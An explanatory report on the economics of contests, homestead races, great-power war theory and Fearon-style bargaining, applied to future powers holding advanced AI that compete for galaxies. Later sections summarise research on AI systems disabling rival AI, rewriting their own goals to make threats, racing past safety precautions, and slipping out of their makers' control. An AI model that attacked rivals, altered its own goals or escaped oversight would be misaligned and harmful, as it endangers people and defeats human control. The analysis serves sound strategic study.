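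Some effort has useful by-products. Sheremeta (2013) notes that society may want firms to spend more on a patent race, because others benefit from the research. Whether this reduces the waste depends on who benefits. If half of whatever a rival spends comes back to it as useful technology, it loses only half of what it spends, so it spends twice as much and the net loss stays the same. If that half goes to outsiders instead, rivals spend as much as they would without the by-products, and the net loss falls by half. A race through space mostly consumes fuel, which is of no use to anyone afterwards, though better engines and telescopes might be useful.

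### Two galaxies

In his exchange with Greenblatt, Wei Dai applied the raffle rule to space. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by using up part of what they own. If they spend cA and cB, player A ends up with

(0.5 − cA) + cA / (cA + cB)

The first term is what A keeps at home and the second is its share of the new galaxy. Each player spends a quarter of a galaxy, as the formula for two rivals predicts, and finishes with three quarters of a galaxy. Together they use up half a galaxy out of two, or a quarter of the total.

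Dai worked out only this case. The other rows below extend his rule by arithmetic to unclaimed prizes of different sizes. They assume a single round in which the players start with 1 unit in total and can't spend more than that.

| Unclaimed prize | Burnt | Held afterwards | Share of everything lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
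| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

The loss is greatest, as a share of the players' holdings and the prize combined, when the prize is worth twice what the players hold. If the prize is larger, they would like to spend more but have nothing left, so the loss becomes a smaller share of the total. A single round cannot destroy more than half of the total on average, even with many rivals or in an all-pay auction, because parties who calculate correctly will not spend more than they hold or more than the prize is worth. If the players start with one solar system and the prize is the rest of the reachable universe, the loss is negligible. Sandberg reached much the same result by working out how little fuel the probes need.

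Repeated rounds can change this a great deal, because players can burn in one round what they won in the round before. Suppose the players compete for a long line of equal galaxies, one at a time, and burn half a galaxy in each round. After ten rounds they have burnt 5 galaxies out of 11, or 45 per cent, and the loss approaches 50 per cent as the line gets longer. With ten players it approaches 90 per cent. But if each prize is ten times as large as everything the players have just won, the loss never rises above about 10 per cent, even though they burn all they hold in every round. This is because nobody burns the last prize, which is larger than all the earlier ones together.

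If colonists have to cross space in many short hops, it is more like the line of equal galaxies, because by the fiftieth hop each new shell of galaxies is only about 4 per cent larger than the one before. Two rivals who met everywhere along the front would lose nearly half of everything over the 165 hops that Dai's distances imply. They could lose more, since a galaxy that serves as a base for reaching others is worth more than what it contains. If that made every prize worth at least twice what the rivals held at the front, they would burn everything they held there at each hop, and little would survive except near the final edge.

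Colonies would suffer these repeated losses only if they could burn whole galaxies before the front moved out of range. If, as seems likely, they could not burn even 1 per cent of a galaxy's mass in that time, they would lose less than 1 per cent in each round, whatever the prize was worth. How fast a colony can burn a star therefore matters more than the exact rule of the contest.

Over many rounds, selection can also favour parties that spend more than would maximise their own gain. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Tullock Contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) showed that the behaviour that survives selection differs from what rivals would choose for their own benefit, and may use up more than the prize is worth. This is because selection rewards doing better than the others. In a raffle for 100 between two parties that care only about their lead, each spends 50 instead of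 25, and together they use up the whole value of the prize. If one party cut its spending to 25, it would end up with more, but its rival would gain even more.

### What people do in laboratory contests

Economists have tested these predictions by paying volunteers to compete for small sums. In an early experiment by Millner and Pratt, which Baye and colleagues describe, pairs competed for a prize of $8. Under the raffle rule, theory predicts that each person will spend $2, and they spent $2.24 on average. When the experimenters set the exponent at 3, Tullock's formula predicted that each pair would spend 150 per cent of the prize between them. They spent 84 per cent, which fits the corrected theory's prediction of at most 100 per cent.

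Later experiments found much more overspending. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that average effort in 30 raffle experiments was 72 per cent higher than theory predicts. At that rate, two equal rivals would together spend 86 per cent of the prize instead of 50. If Dai's players overspent by as much, they would lose 43 per cent of everything in a single round instead of 25. In a typical experiment, almost 80 per cent of participants spend more than predicted, and in some studies the average participant lost money.

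People seem to overspend for several reasons. Some like winning. When Sheremeta ran a contest with no prize, some participants still spent money, and they also spent more than others when there was a prize. Other people make mistakes, act on impulse or care more about beating their opponent than about how much money they make. Groups overspend more than individuals, possibly because people feel loyal to their own side and hostile to the other.

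Overconfidence can lower or raise spending, depending on the number of rivals. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) considers rivals who overestimate how much their own effort achieves. Two such rivals spend less than accurate ones because each thinks it is already ahead. If both count their own effort double, each spends 22 units instead of 25 on a prize worth 100. With ten rivals, nobody feels safely ahead, and the same mistake raises their total spending from 90 units to about 149. That is more than the prize is worth, though each rival expects to gain.

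We probably shouldn't apply the figure of 72 per cent to space. An AI system planning a launch over centuries is unlikely to act on impulse, and it could check its calculations. But a power holder could still value winning for its own sake, even on reflection, and instruct its AI systems accordingly. The theory does better at predicting what raises or lowers spending. Sheremeta reports that in the laboratory, as in the theory, total effort rises with the size of the prize and the number of contestants, and falls when the rivals are unequal or luck matters more. These patterns come from the incentives, so they are more likely to hold for other kinds of minds. But experimenters choose the rule of the contest, so we can't learn from experiments which rule a race between galaxies would follow.

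### Races for land

American homesteading involved much larger stakes. Between 1862 and 1934, the United States government transferred 270 million acres to private owners under the Homestead Act. A settler could claim 160 acres by living on the land and improving it, but had to get there before anyone else. Economists who follow Anderson and Hill's *The Race for Property Rights* (1990) associate this rule with a heavy loss of wealth.

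The loss came from settling too early. Suppose a plot can't be farmed at a profit until 1890, when it will be worth $1,000, and farming it before then loses $100 a year. Without rivals, a farmer would arrive in 1890. But someone else could take the plot in 1889 and still come out $900 ahead, and a third person could arrive in 1888. Ignoring interest, the race ends in 1880, when ten years of losses equal the plot's $1,000 value. If the government had auctioned the plot in 1880, the buyer would have paid close to $1,000 and left the land empty until 1890, so the public would have had the money and nobody would have farmed at a loss.

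Whitney's university course notes, *Economics 357*, quote the claim that premature farming wiped out much of the value of American land. That is probably too strong as a general rule, because it assumes all settlers were equally good at farming bad land. A settler who lost only $50 a year on such land could arrive just before everyone else in 1880 and keep almost half the plot's value. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* describes the same correction in the wider literature. Early models assumed identical users and predicted that they would waste all the gains, while later theory and observation found that some gains survive.

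In Oklahoma, the government opened some surveyed land to crowds who raced for it and distributed other land by lottery. Bohanon and Coelho (1998), in *The Costs of Free Land*, compared the two methods and concluded that participants dissipated some, if not all, of what they gained from the free land. The estimate is imprecise partly because nobody recorded what each person gave up to take part. The total loss also depends on the number of racers, since those who got no land still paid for horses and lost weeks of work. *How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings* (2020) used land grant records and censuses and found that historical accounts greatly overstate how many people took part. Allen and Leonard (2020), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, have since improved the evidence on these races with data on the time and place of more than 73,000 claims.

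These races are good evidence that people will use up real resources to be first, even when everyone would be better off waiting. But the settlers had a government that recognised the winner's title, so they could stop racing once someone had claimed a plot. They also used mostly their own labour, which limited how much each could waste, and that limit would not apply to a power holder with the resources of a galaxy.

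The rush also had an effect that the settlers did not intend. Allen and Leonard (2026) argue in *Why the Rush?* that homesteading filled contested regions so quickly that the United States established its sovereignty there without using military force. For the government, this made the haste worthwhile even if it ruined many farmers, but anyone else with a claim to the land lost a larger contest over who would control it. A power holder in space might likewise encourage its colonists to hurry so that they occupied a region before a rival could dispute it, even knowing that they would waste much of what they found.

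## Whether more great powers have meant more war

The homesteaders mostly raced one another peacefully, but states that want the same territory sometimes fight for it. Since the 1960s, political scientists have argued over whether war becomes more likely as the number of great powers rises. They call a system with two great powers bipolar and one with three or more multipolar, so the two groups racing for a galaxy would form a bipolar system. Both sides assume that states live in anarchy, meaning that no higher authority protects them or enforces their promises. Power holders in a multipolar future would also lack such an authority.

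### Why two powers might be safer than five

Mearsheimer's *Back to the Future* (1990), a forecast of Europe's prospects after the Cold War, begins by counting the pairs of states that could fight. Among n powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers make 1 pair, five make 10 and ten make 45. If every pair had an independent 1 per cent chance of going to war in a given decade, the chance of at least one war would be 1 per cent with two powers, about 10 per cent with five and 36 per cent with ten.

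These figures exaggerate the difference, because the more powers divide the same world, the smaller each one is. A war between two of n equal powers involves only 2/n of the world. If each pair goes to war with probability p, the average share of the world at war is

n(n − 1)/2 × p × 2/n = (n − 1)p

With five powers, this share is four times as large as with two. It would stay the same only if the chance of war for each pair fell to a quarter of what it is with two powers.

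Mearsheimer expects war to become more likely as the number of great powers grows. With several powers, two can gang up on a third. States that could jointly stop an aggressor may each leave the job to the others, or stay out in the hope that their rivals will exhaust one another. By the time they join forces, the aggressor may have won. Alliances also shift, so two states may have little time to learn what each will tolerate before they become friends or find new enemies. In a bipolar system, neither power has a major ally to rely on, so each builds up its own strength. Each also learns over the years how far it can push the other.

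Allies can also drag one another into war. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, compares the crises of 1914 and 1956. In 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary were close enough to equals that Germany could not let its ally collapse, so when Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and hoped the United States would go along. But they needed the United States far more than it needed them, and it used financial pressure to make them stop.

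Waltz grants that two rival powers tend to overreact. Each takes any gain by the other as its own loss, and responds to events in places it would otherwise ignore. He prefers this to the miscalculations of a multipolar system because he thinks that, at worst, it wastes money on unnecessary arms and leads to limited wars. In effect, he accepts more waste in return for less destruction. This seems a good bargain for states that spend a fraction of their income on arms, but it would be a worse one for power holders who could turn most of a galaxy into weapons.

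### Why five powers might be safer than two

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued the opposite, that more great powers make war less likely. Wayman (1984), who later tested both theories in *Bipolarity and War*, traces their case to two mechanisms. With only two sides, every dispute divides the world along the same line, and each side comes to see the other as the enemy. With more powers, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next, and some states stay on good enough terms with both parties to mediate.

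The other mechanism is divided attention. A power with many possible rivals can't concentrate on any one of them, so two states are less likely to get into an arms race in which each responds to every move the other makes.

Divided attention would not be enough by itself to reduce war. If each power splits a fixed amount of hostility equally among the others, the chance of war between any two is a quarter as high with five powers as with two, but each power has four possible opponents instead of one. There are more wars, but each involves a smaller share of the world, so the average share at war does not change. Arms races behave similarly. A power that builds eight warships when its only rival builds ten might build only four in response to ten from each of two rivals, but if both rivals build ten, it still builds eight in total. So Deutsch and Singer's argument works only if total hostility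 falls, which depends on the friendships that cut across disputes.

Waltz thinks divided attention makes matters worse, because a power with too many others to watch will misjudge some of them. Friendships that cut across disputes can also backfire. Wayman points out that a state under pressure on one issue has a reason to inflame another issue that splits its opponents. The Soviet Union, for example, won favour with anti-communist Arab governments by arming them against Israel.

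### One power far ahead

Mearsheimer argued that great powers are safest when they are roughly equal. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the huge lead of the United States after the Cold War was peaceful and likely to last for decades. He reasoned that when no coalition can match the leading state, challenging it is pointless and the other large states have no reason to fight over rank.

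Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) argued that a world with only one great power still produces wars, though not between great powers. A weak state that quarrels with the leader has no rival great power to protect it, so it must give in or find some way to defend itself. The leader also has no equal to restrain it. The United States fought Iraq in 1991 and again in 2003, and no other great power defended Iraq either time. A power holder with a large lead in AI might likewise face no serious rival and still fight its weaker neighbours.

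A common government does not reliably end war either. The deadliest wars of the century after Napoleon took place inside states. Estimates of deaths in the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China that began in 1851, reach 20 million. Any comparison of many powers with a singleton therefore has to include the civil wars the singleton might suffer, which a count of wars between states leaves out.

### How often and how large

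J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published an influential statistical test in 1972. They estimated the capabilities of each great power at roughly five-year intervals from 1820 to 1965 and calculated how unequally the powers shared them. They then compared this inequality with the amount of war that followed, measured in nation-months, so that two states fighting for a year count as 24. When a few states held most of the capabilities, more war followed in the nineteenth century but less in the twentieth.

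Wayman used an updated version of the same data and separated the number of wars from their size. He called a system bipolar if the two strongest states held more than half of all great-power capabilities.

| | Bipolar years (%) | Multipolar years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the period 1815–1965 | 66 | 34 |
| Share of wars involving great powers | 73 | 27 |
| Large wars, as a share of the wars in those years | 25 | 75 |

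Wars began slightly less often in multipolar years, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The wars that began in those years were much larger and included both world wars. Moving the dividing lines weakens this pattern but does not reverse it.

Losses depend far more on the size of wars than on small differences in their number. According to Mearsheimer, the two world wars killed some 50 million Europeans, while the two conflicts in Europe between 1945 and 1990, in Hungary and Cyprus, probably killed no more than 15,000 people in total. It would take more than 6,000 conflicts of that average size to match the death toll of the world wars. A system with fewer wars can therefore be much more destructive. But this also means the case against multipolar systems depends heavily on two wars, which began only 25 years apart and involved many of the same states.

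Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that wars were most frequent when concentration was moderate and less frequent when it was low or high. If so, researchers who fit a straight line could find opposite slopes in different periods, even if nothing about states had changed. Wayman's figures show that concentration was lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War. If Mansfield's finding holds, such times should see few wars, which is compatible with Wayman's finding that those few can be enormous.

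Concentration combines the number of great powers with the inequality among them. Mansfield found that both affect war, and that the effect of each depends on the other. Adding a sixth power to five equal ones may therefore have a different effect from adding one to a system that a single state nearly controls, and no one number of powers is safest in all circumstances.

Alliances complicate this further. Wayman found almost no relation between how tightly the great powers were grouped into blocs and how unequally they shared capabilities. In the twentieth century, less war followed when the blocs loosened. The correlation was −0.56, so changes in alliances account for about 31 per cent of the variation in war. In the nineteenth century, more war followed when the blocs loosened. Wayman suggests that Waltz may be right about power while Deutsch and Singer are right about alliances, in which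 case the safest arrangement would be two dominant powers without rigid blocs. This theory fits the twentieth century, but he had to look for a separate explanation of the nineteenth.

*War in the Modern Great Power System* (Levy 1983) covers wars from 1495 to 1975. This much longer record also gives little support to a simple rule linking the number of great powers to war. Levy's later review chapter, *War and Peace*, reports that great powers fought one another about once a decade on average, but that these wars became much less frequent over time. The nineteenth century was exceptionally peaceful even though Europe had about five great powers. In Levy's data, war is most likely to break out while another war is under way, and this effect disappears once the first war ends. This fits the idea that local wars draw in other powers, which would help explain how a multipolar system can have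 few wars but very large ones.

### Why the record settles so little

On the usual account, Europe had several great powers from the beginning of its state system until 1945, and then two for about 45 years. Waltz and Mearsheimer therefore rest much of their case on a single bipolar period. If great-power wars occurred at random at their average rate of one a decade, the chance of a 45-year gap would be about one in 90. But the rate had already been falling, and at three wars a century, Levy's count for the twentieth, the chance is about one in four.

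Mearsheimer notes that multipolar Europe also went without a major war for periods about as long as the Cold War, from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914. He argues that relations among the great powers worsened late in both periods, whereas the Cold War became steadily less dangerous. This difference is real, but the comparison covers only three cases.

The two Cold War rivals also acquired nuclear weapons almost as soon as the bipolar period began, the United States in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. Waltz accepts that two-power rivalry alone can hardly explain the long peace, since some of the Cold War's crises might well have led to war in earlier times. A state can sensibly start a conventional war if it thinks it will probably win, but it would need to be certain of winning before it attacked an enemy that might survive the first strike and destroy its cities. Waltz concludes that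 the probability of a major war between nuclear states approaches zero.

If Waltz is right, nuclear weapons matter more than the number of powers, and five states that can all retaliate may be safer than two that can't. But the weapons did not end the waste. Once both superpowers could survive an attack and strike back, extra warheads gave them no more security, yet both kept building them. Waltz calls this a puzzle and says the answer lies inside the two countries. His theory of the international system therefore doesn't explain one of the largest examples of waste in the case that best supports it.

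In a later article, Waltz distinguished the arrival of nuclear weapons, which changed individual states, from a change in the number of great powers, which alters the whole system. The distinction is clear in theory but cannot separate the effects of the two changes, which happened within four years of each other. Mearsheimer adds rough equality between the superpowers as a third cause of the peace and says nobody can state precisely how much each contributed. He also concedes that no empirical study is conclusive and that his argument rests mainly on deduction.

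Researchers also disagree about which systems were bipolar. Mearsheimer lists Athens and Sparta as an apparent example of two powers going to war. Wayman cites the same war as an example of the dangers of multipolarity, because both cities depended on their allies. His definition makes about two thirds of the years from 1815 to 1965 bipolar. At least three quarters of those bipolar years came before the Cold War, and Waltz and Mearsheimer consider the system multipolar until then. Wayman is therefore testing a different claim from theirs.

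Researchers disagree even more when they count blocs of allies. On Wayman's measure, which covers only the great powers, alliances in the 1950s were more bipolar than in any decade since Napoleon. On a measure by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, which covers all states, the 1950s were among the four most multipolar decades. Bueno de Mesquita counted the pairs of blocs that might clash and found more war when there were more such pairs, the opposite of Wayman's result for the same century. His list for 1960 included a bloc made up of Finland and Mongolia. Adding it to the ten others raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did.

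### What carries over to holders of advanced AI

Simply applying the pair formula to the future would be a mistake. Ten thousand power holders would form about 50 million pairs, but most of those pairs, like Finland and Mongolia, might have nothing to fight over. Wayman expects the risk to depend on how many pairs are hostile enough to fear each other. In Forethought's model, 10,000 holders might include just one bodhisattva and one rival, and they would be the only pair with a reason to fight over the distant galaxies. As with racing, incompatible aims probably matter more than the number of holders.

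The dangers of misjudging a coalition or depending on a reckless ally could arise among any parties, not just states, that are roughly equal, need one another's help and can't be sure what the others will do. AI might help power holders predict one another, but their rivals would have equally capable AI. Historical rates of war are much less likely than these dangers to carry over to a future with many power holders, since even among states the rates changed greatly over five centuries.

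States cannot copy themselves, and the number of great powers changes slowly. In Wayman's data, it stayed between four and eight for 150 years. An AI system that could copy itself and build its own factories might double its strength in months. Such fast growth could make it less dependent on allies, one of the advantages Mearsheimer sees in having only two powers, but could also upset a balance of power before anyone else noticed. Copying also makes powers harder to count. If one holder split into a thousand independent copies, they would form 499,500 pairs, but they might never quarrel if they kept the same aim.

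Great powers have also usually survived defeat. Germany lost the First World War and was strong enough to start another world war 21 years later. In a draft paper on how many superintelligent AI systems to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider attacks that would permanently disable a rival. In their basic model, the first AI system succeeds if it can prepare and carry out its attack before the second system, which starts later, has built a defence. If the attack takes 30 days and the defence takes ten, a rival that starts 15 days late has its defence ready on day 25 and survives, but one that starts 25 days late isn't ready until day 35 and is permanently disabled.

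Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still tentatively judge that a future with many such systems would be safer for humanity than a future with one. If a tenth of all such systems shared human values, a single winner would have a 90 per cent chance of not sharing them, whereas a large population would include some that took humanity's side. They make an exception for persistent conflict, in which people could die even if nobody meant to harm them. We cannot judge from the history of great powers how likely such conflict is, because no state has ever been in a position to win permanently. Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler each looked as though they might dominate Europe, but were eventually defeated by coalitions that had years to form.

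## Whether powers with advanced AI would fight or race

War destroys part of what both sides want, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division a war would produce. States have often fought anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents rational leaders from reaching such an agreement. The obstacles he identified also apply to power holders with advanced AI, though AI would make some smaller and others larger.

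Suppose A and B both claim a galaxy worth 1, and both know that A would win a war with probability 0.6. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. In general, if A wins with probability p and the two sides lose c_A and c_B by fighting, the bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. More destructive weapons widen this range by increasing the losses. If each side would lose 0.3, both would prefer any split that gave A between 0.3 and 0.9 to war.

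The result requires that neither side likes to gamble, meaning each prefers half the galaxy to an even chance of all or nothing. A rival that considers half a galaxy worthless doesn't meet this condition, but Fearon doubts that many leaders have thought this way, with Hitler a possible exception. Bargaining between ordinary rivals can still fail because they hide information, cannot make binding promises or want something they cannot divide.

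### When neither side can show its strength

The bargaining range can vanish if the two sides disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at 60 per cent and B puts its own at 70, A will demand at least 0.5 and B at least 0.6, which together are more than there is to divide. In 1904 Russia was almost certain that it could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working.

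War can also begin when one side does not know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose A can make a single demand, and thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 25 per cent chance that it would cost B only 0.1. If A demands 0.7, B gives in either way. If A demands 0.9, B gives in only if war would cost it 0.3. Otherwise they fight and A gets 0.5, so A's average is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. This is more than the certain 0.7, so A demands 0.9 and accepts a 25 per cent chance of war. B gains nothing by announcing that it is willing to fight, because it would announce this whether or not it was true.

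AI systems might be able to prove such things. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that two systems could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. Japan could have used something like this to prove its strength without revealing its plan.

However, this may not be possible when it is most needed. A party that stops to design a more transparent successor could fall behind its rivals, and early systems may be able to start a war before they can inspect one another. Much later, the only way to learn how willing a vast civilisation is to fight might be to simulate it, which would take a lot of resources. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to war between people and AI systems, and argues that failures of information are especially likely there because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Two states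 that each relied on secret AI systems would also struggle to measure each other's capabilities.

### Promises that a stronger party would break

Even if the two sides know everything about each other, a side that is growing stronger may be unable to commit to staying moderate. Suppose the galaxy yields 1 unit a year, and both sides value each year's yield at nine tenths of the previous year's, so that the total of all future yields is worth 10 units today. Each side would lose 1 unit by fighting a war. B would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but from next year A would win with probability 0.8.

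If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 units. A can offer B this year's entire yield, 1 unit, to prevent an attack. But from next year A will be strong enough to take 90% of each year's yield, because B would then gain no more than the remaining 10% by fighting. If B waits, it gets at most 1 unit this year and a total of 0.9 units from all later years, or 1.9 units altogether. A does not want a war, and B does not expect A to start one later. B attacks because, as Fearon explains, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept.

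With δ for the value of next year's yield relative to this year's (0.9 here), and p₁ and p₂ for A's chances of winning now and later, B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

If B's chance of winning fell only from 70 to 66 per cent, A could prevent the war, but only by giving up all of this year's yield. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can explain all the commitment failures Fearon describes. Advanced AI could shift power much faster than states are used to. A state that expects its rival's AI systems to start improving themselves within months has, like B, a motive to attack before its chance of winning falls.

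A could try to give away some of its new strength. States in eighteenth-century Europe sometimes let their neighbours gain territory to match their own conquests, and a leading AI power might share its systems or its chips. But a concession is dangerous if it changes who would win the next dispute. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it could not trust Stalin not to use them to demand more. Fearon argues that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would abruptly change the odds of winning. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because states can transfer computing power in small amounts.

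A large advantage from striking first can also prevent any stable division. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and each side loses 10% of the total at stake by fighting. No division can then keep the peace, because A will attack if it gets less than 65% and B will attack if A gets more than 55%. Fearon thinks such advantages rarely cause war by themselves, since the states that feared a first strike in July 1914 had already lived in peace with the same weapons. But they narrow the range of possible settlements, which makes other bargaining problems harder to solve.

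Cyberweapons might give the attacker this kind of advantage. If a program has 1,000 flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random, the chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found is one in 1,000. If the defender repairs 990, an attack through one randomly found flaw will fail 99 per cent of the time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect cyberwar to favour attackers when both sides invest little, and possibly defenders when both invest more.

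AI systems might also make binding promises that states cannot. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then refuse to cooperate. Two AI systems could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If A could bind itself in either of these ways, it could promise B 70 per cent of the yield for ever. B would get 7 units instead of the 6 it expects from war, and A would get 3 instead of 2. But each would have to check that the other's machines really run the code the other has shown it.

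### Prizes that nobody can divide

Fearon is less persuaded that indivisible prizes cause wars, since the parties can usually pay one another, take turns or draw lots. Clifton's agenda describes a version of drawing lots that comes from Powell. If A and B both trust a simulation of their war in which A wins 60 per cent of the time, they can run it once and give the winner everything. A can then expect 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would expect from fighting, and B 0.4 instead of 0.3.

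But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing, while a real war would still give it an expected 0.5. The method therefore works only if both sides can bind themselves to accept the result, which requires solving the commitment problem. Although rivals can easily divide a galaxy by allotting stars, at most one of them can have sole possession of superintelligent AI. They could still agree to build such a system jointly or not at all.

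### Racing to commit

Stronger commitments could also cause wars. In the game of chicken, two drivers drive towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In Clifton's version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, the other loses 1, and a crash costs each of them 10. A driver wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window and making sure the other sees it. If neither can see what the other is doing, each expects to gain by throwing out the wheel if they think the other is less than 10 per cent likely to do the same, so they crash if both think this.

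Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems could face this temptation on a much larger scale. A system that cares only about the consequences of its actions will give in to a rival's commitment if it cannot change it, so rivals gain by committing first and may do so before they have thought carefully. He imagines two systems, A and B, that each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of a fair demand. Years later they meet and cannot back down. If A had committed to accepting no less than 0.62 of the galaxy and B no less than 0.42, they would fight over the 0.04 that both claim, even though without those commitments both would have preferred any split between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

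Kokotajlo argues that even highly intelligent systems that foresaw this problem might commit themselves before they were wise enough to do it well, because each would benefit from hurrying even though they would benefit collectively from waiting. He says he is not certain that the problem is a big one. Humans seldom bind themselves so completely, but an AI system could do so by altering its own code. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that a system might change its own goals to promise and threaten more effectively.

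Transparency may help a party discover a rival's dangerous commitment in time to stop it, but it may also encourage such commitments, since parties have little reason to make ones their rivals cannot see. Clifton instead proposes conditional commitments, such as a promise to begin a second round of bargaining if the two sides' first demands are incompatible. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a blog post from April 2025, originally argued that a system could escape the pressure to commit first by not simulating its rival until it had committed. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap from escalating into disaster. Nobody has yet shown that the problem has a general solution.

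### Racing without fighting

Powers that settled peacefully would still waste resources on weapons. In Fearon's model, A gets the larger share because it would probably win a war, so B can improve its share by arming even if the war never happens. If the shares followed the raffle rule, two equal rivals would together spend half the value of the galaxy on weapons they never used.

Fear, as well as greed, can drive arms races. A state that arms only to defend itself may alarm its neighbours, who then arm too and leave it no safer than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It can account for a great deal of arms spending, but Fearon argues that it cannot account for war by itself, because it does not explain why frightened states fail to reach a bargain.

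*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which teams developing AI give up safety to go faster. Each team has a level of skill and chooses what share of the full precautions to take, from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus that share, and the highest score wins. If the winner has taken 0.7 of the precautions, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

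Hostility between teams causes much of the danger in a race. Suppose precautions are measured from 0 to 1, the winner's level of precautions equals the chance of avoiding disaster, and everyone knows that the leader can take up to 0.3 more precautions than the runner-up and still win. Suppose also that each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the leader takes precautions of 0.5, the runner-up can win by taking slightly less than 0.2. The leader must therefore cut its precautions to 0.3, so that the runner-up cannot overtake it even by taking none, and the chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. If each team instead thought a rival's safe success worth half as much as its own, the leader could keep its precautions at 0.6, because the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it, and the chance of disaster would be 40 per cent.

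The table gives the percentage chance of disaster in their model when each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 and every team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 23 |
| 5 | 20 | 33 | 45 |
| 10 | 60 | 64 | 65 |

With more teams, it is more likely that one is close behind the leader. But a third team can slightly reduce the danger if teams hardly mind losing to one another and each knows only its own skill. The best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, so it can take more precautions.

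More surprisingly, teams that know one another's skill may take more risks. Fearon's model suggests that rivals who know each other's strength should find it easier to agree, but these teams cannot bargain. A team that does not know where it stands may give up safety for nothing, while a leader that can see a rival just behind it knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. But the race model covers only what teams know about one another's skill. If they could also see one another's precautions, each could promise to be careful for as long as the others were.

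### Restraint or sabotage

States might avoid the race if they saw how badly it could end. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should build superintelligent AI before China does. That argument assumes that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. The paper accepts this assumption for the sake of argument and identifies three dangers that follow from it. Other nuclear powers would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, they could use it to overthrow their own government.

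They conclude that each state would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their argument requires that a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, though their table swaps these two figures. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it can expect 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. It should therefore hold back if q is above one in nine, so inspections need not be close to perfect.

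This depends heavily on how bad the race looks to the states that could win it. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back. If a state could expect 11 from racing alone, it would race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman describe a state that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own project and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build superintelligence if the state holds back. That state would race, unless inspections reduced the second figure to 5 per cent.

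Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because such a project would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Arms control often fails because inspectors learn too much about a country's other weapons, but states could keep these data centres apart from the computers their armies use. They admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

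In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could deter a state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They expect that rivals would respond to such an attempt first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They recommend that states make clear what would provoke an attack, and build data centres far from cities so that fewer people would be in danger.

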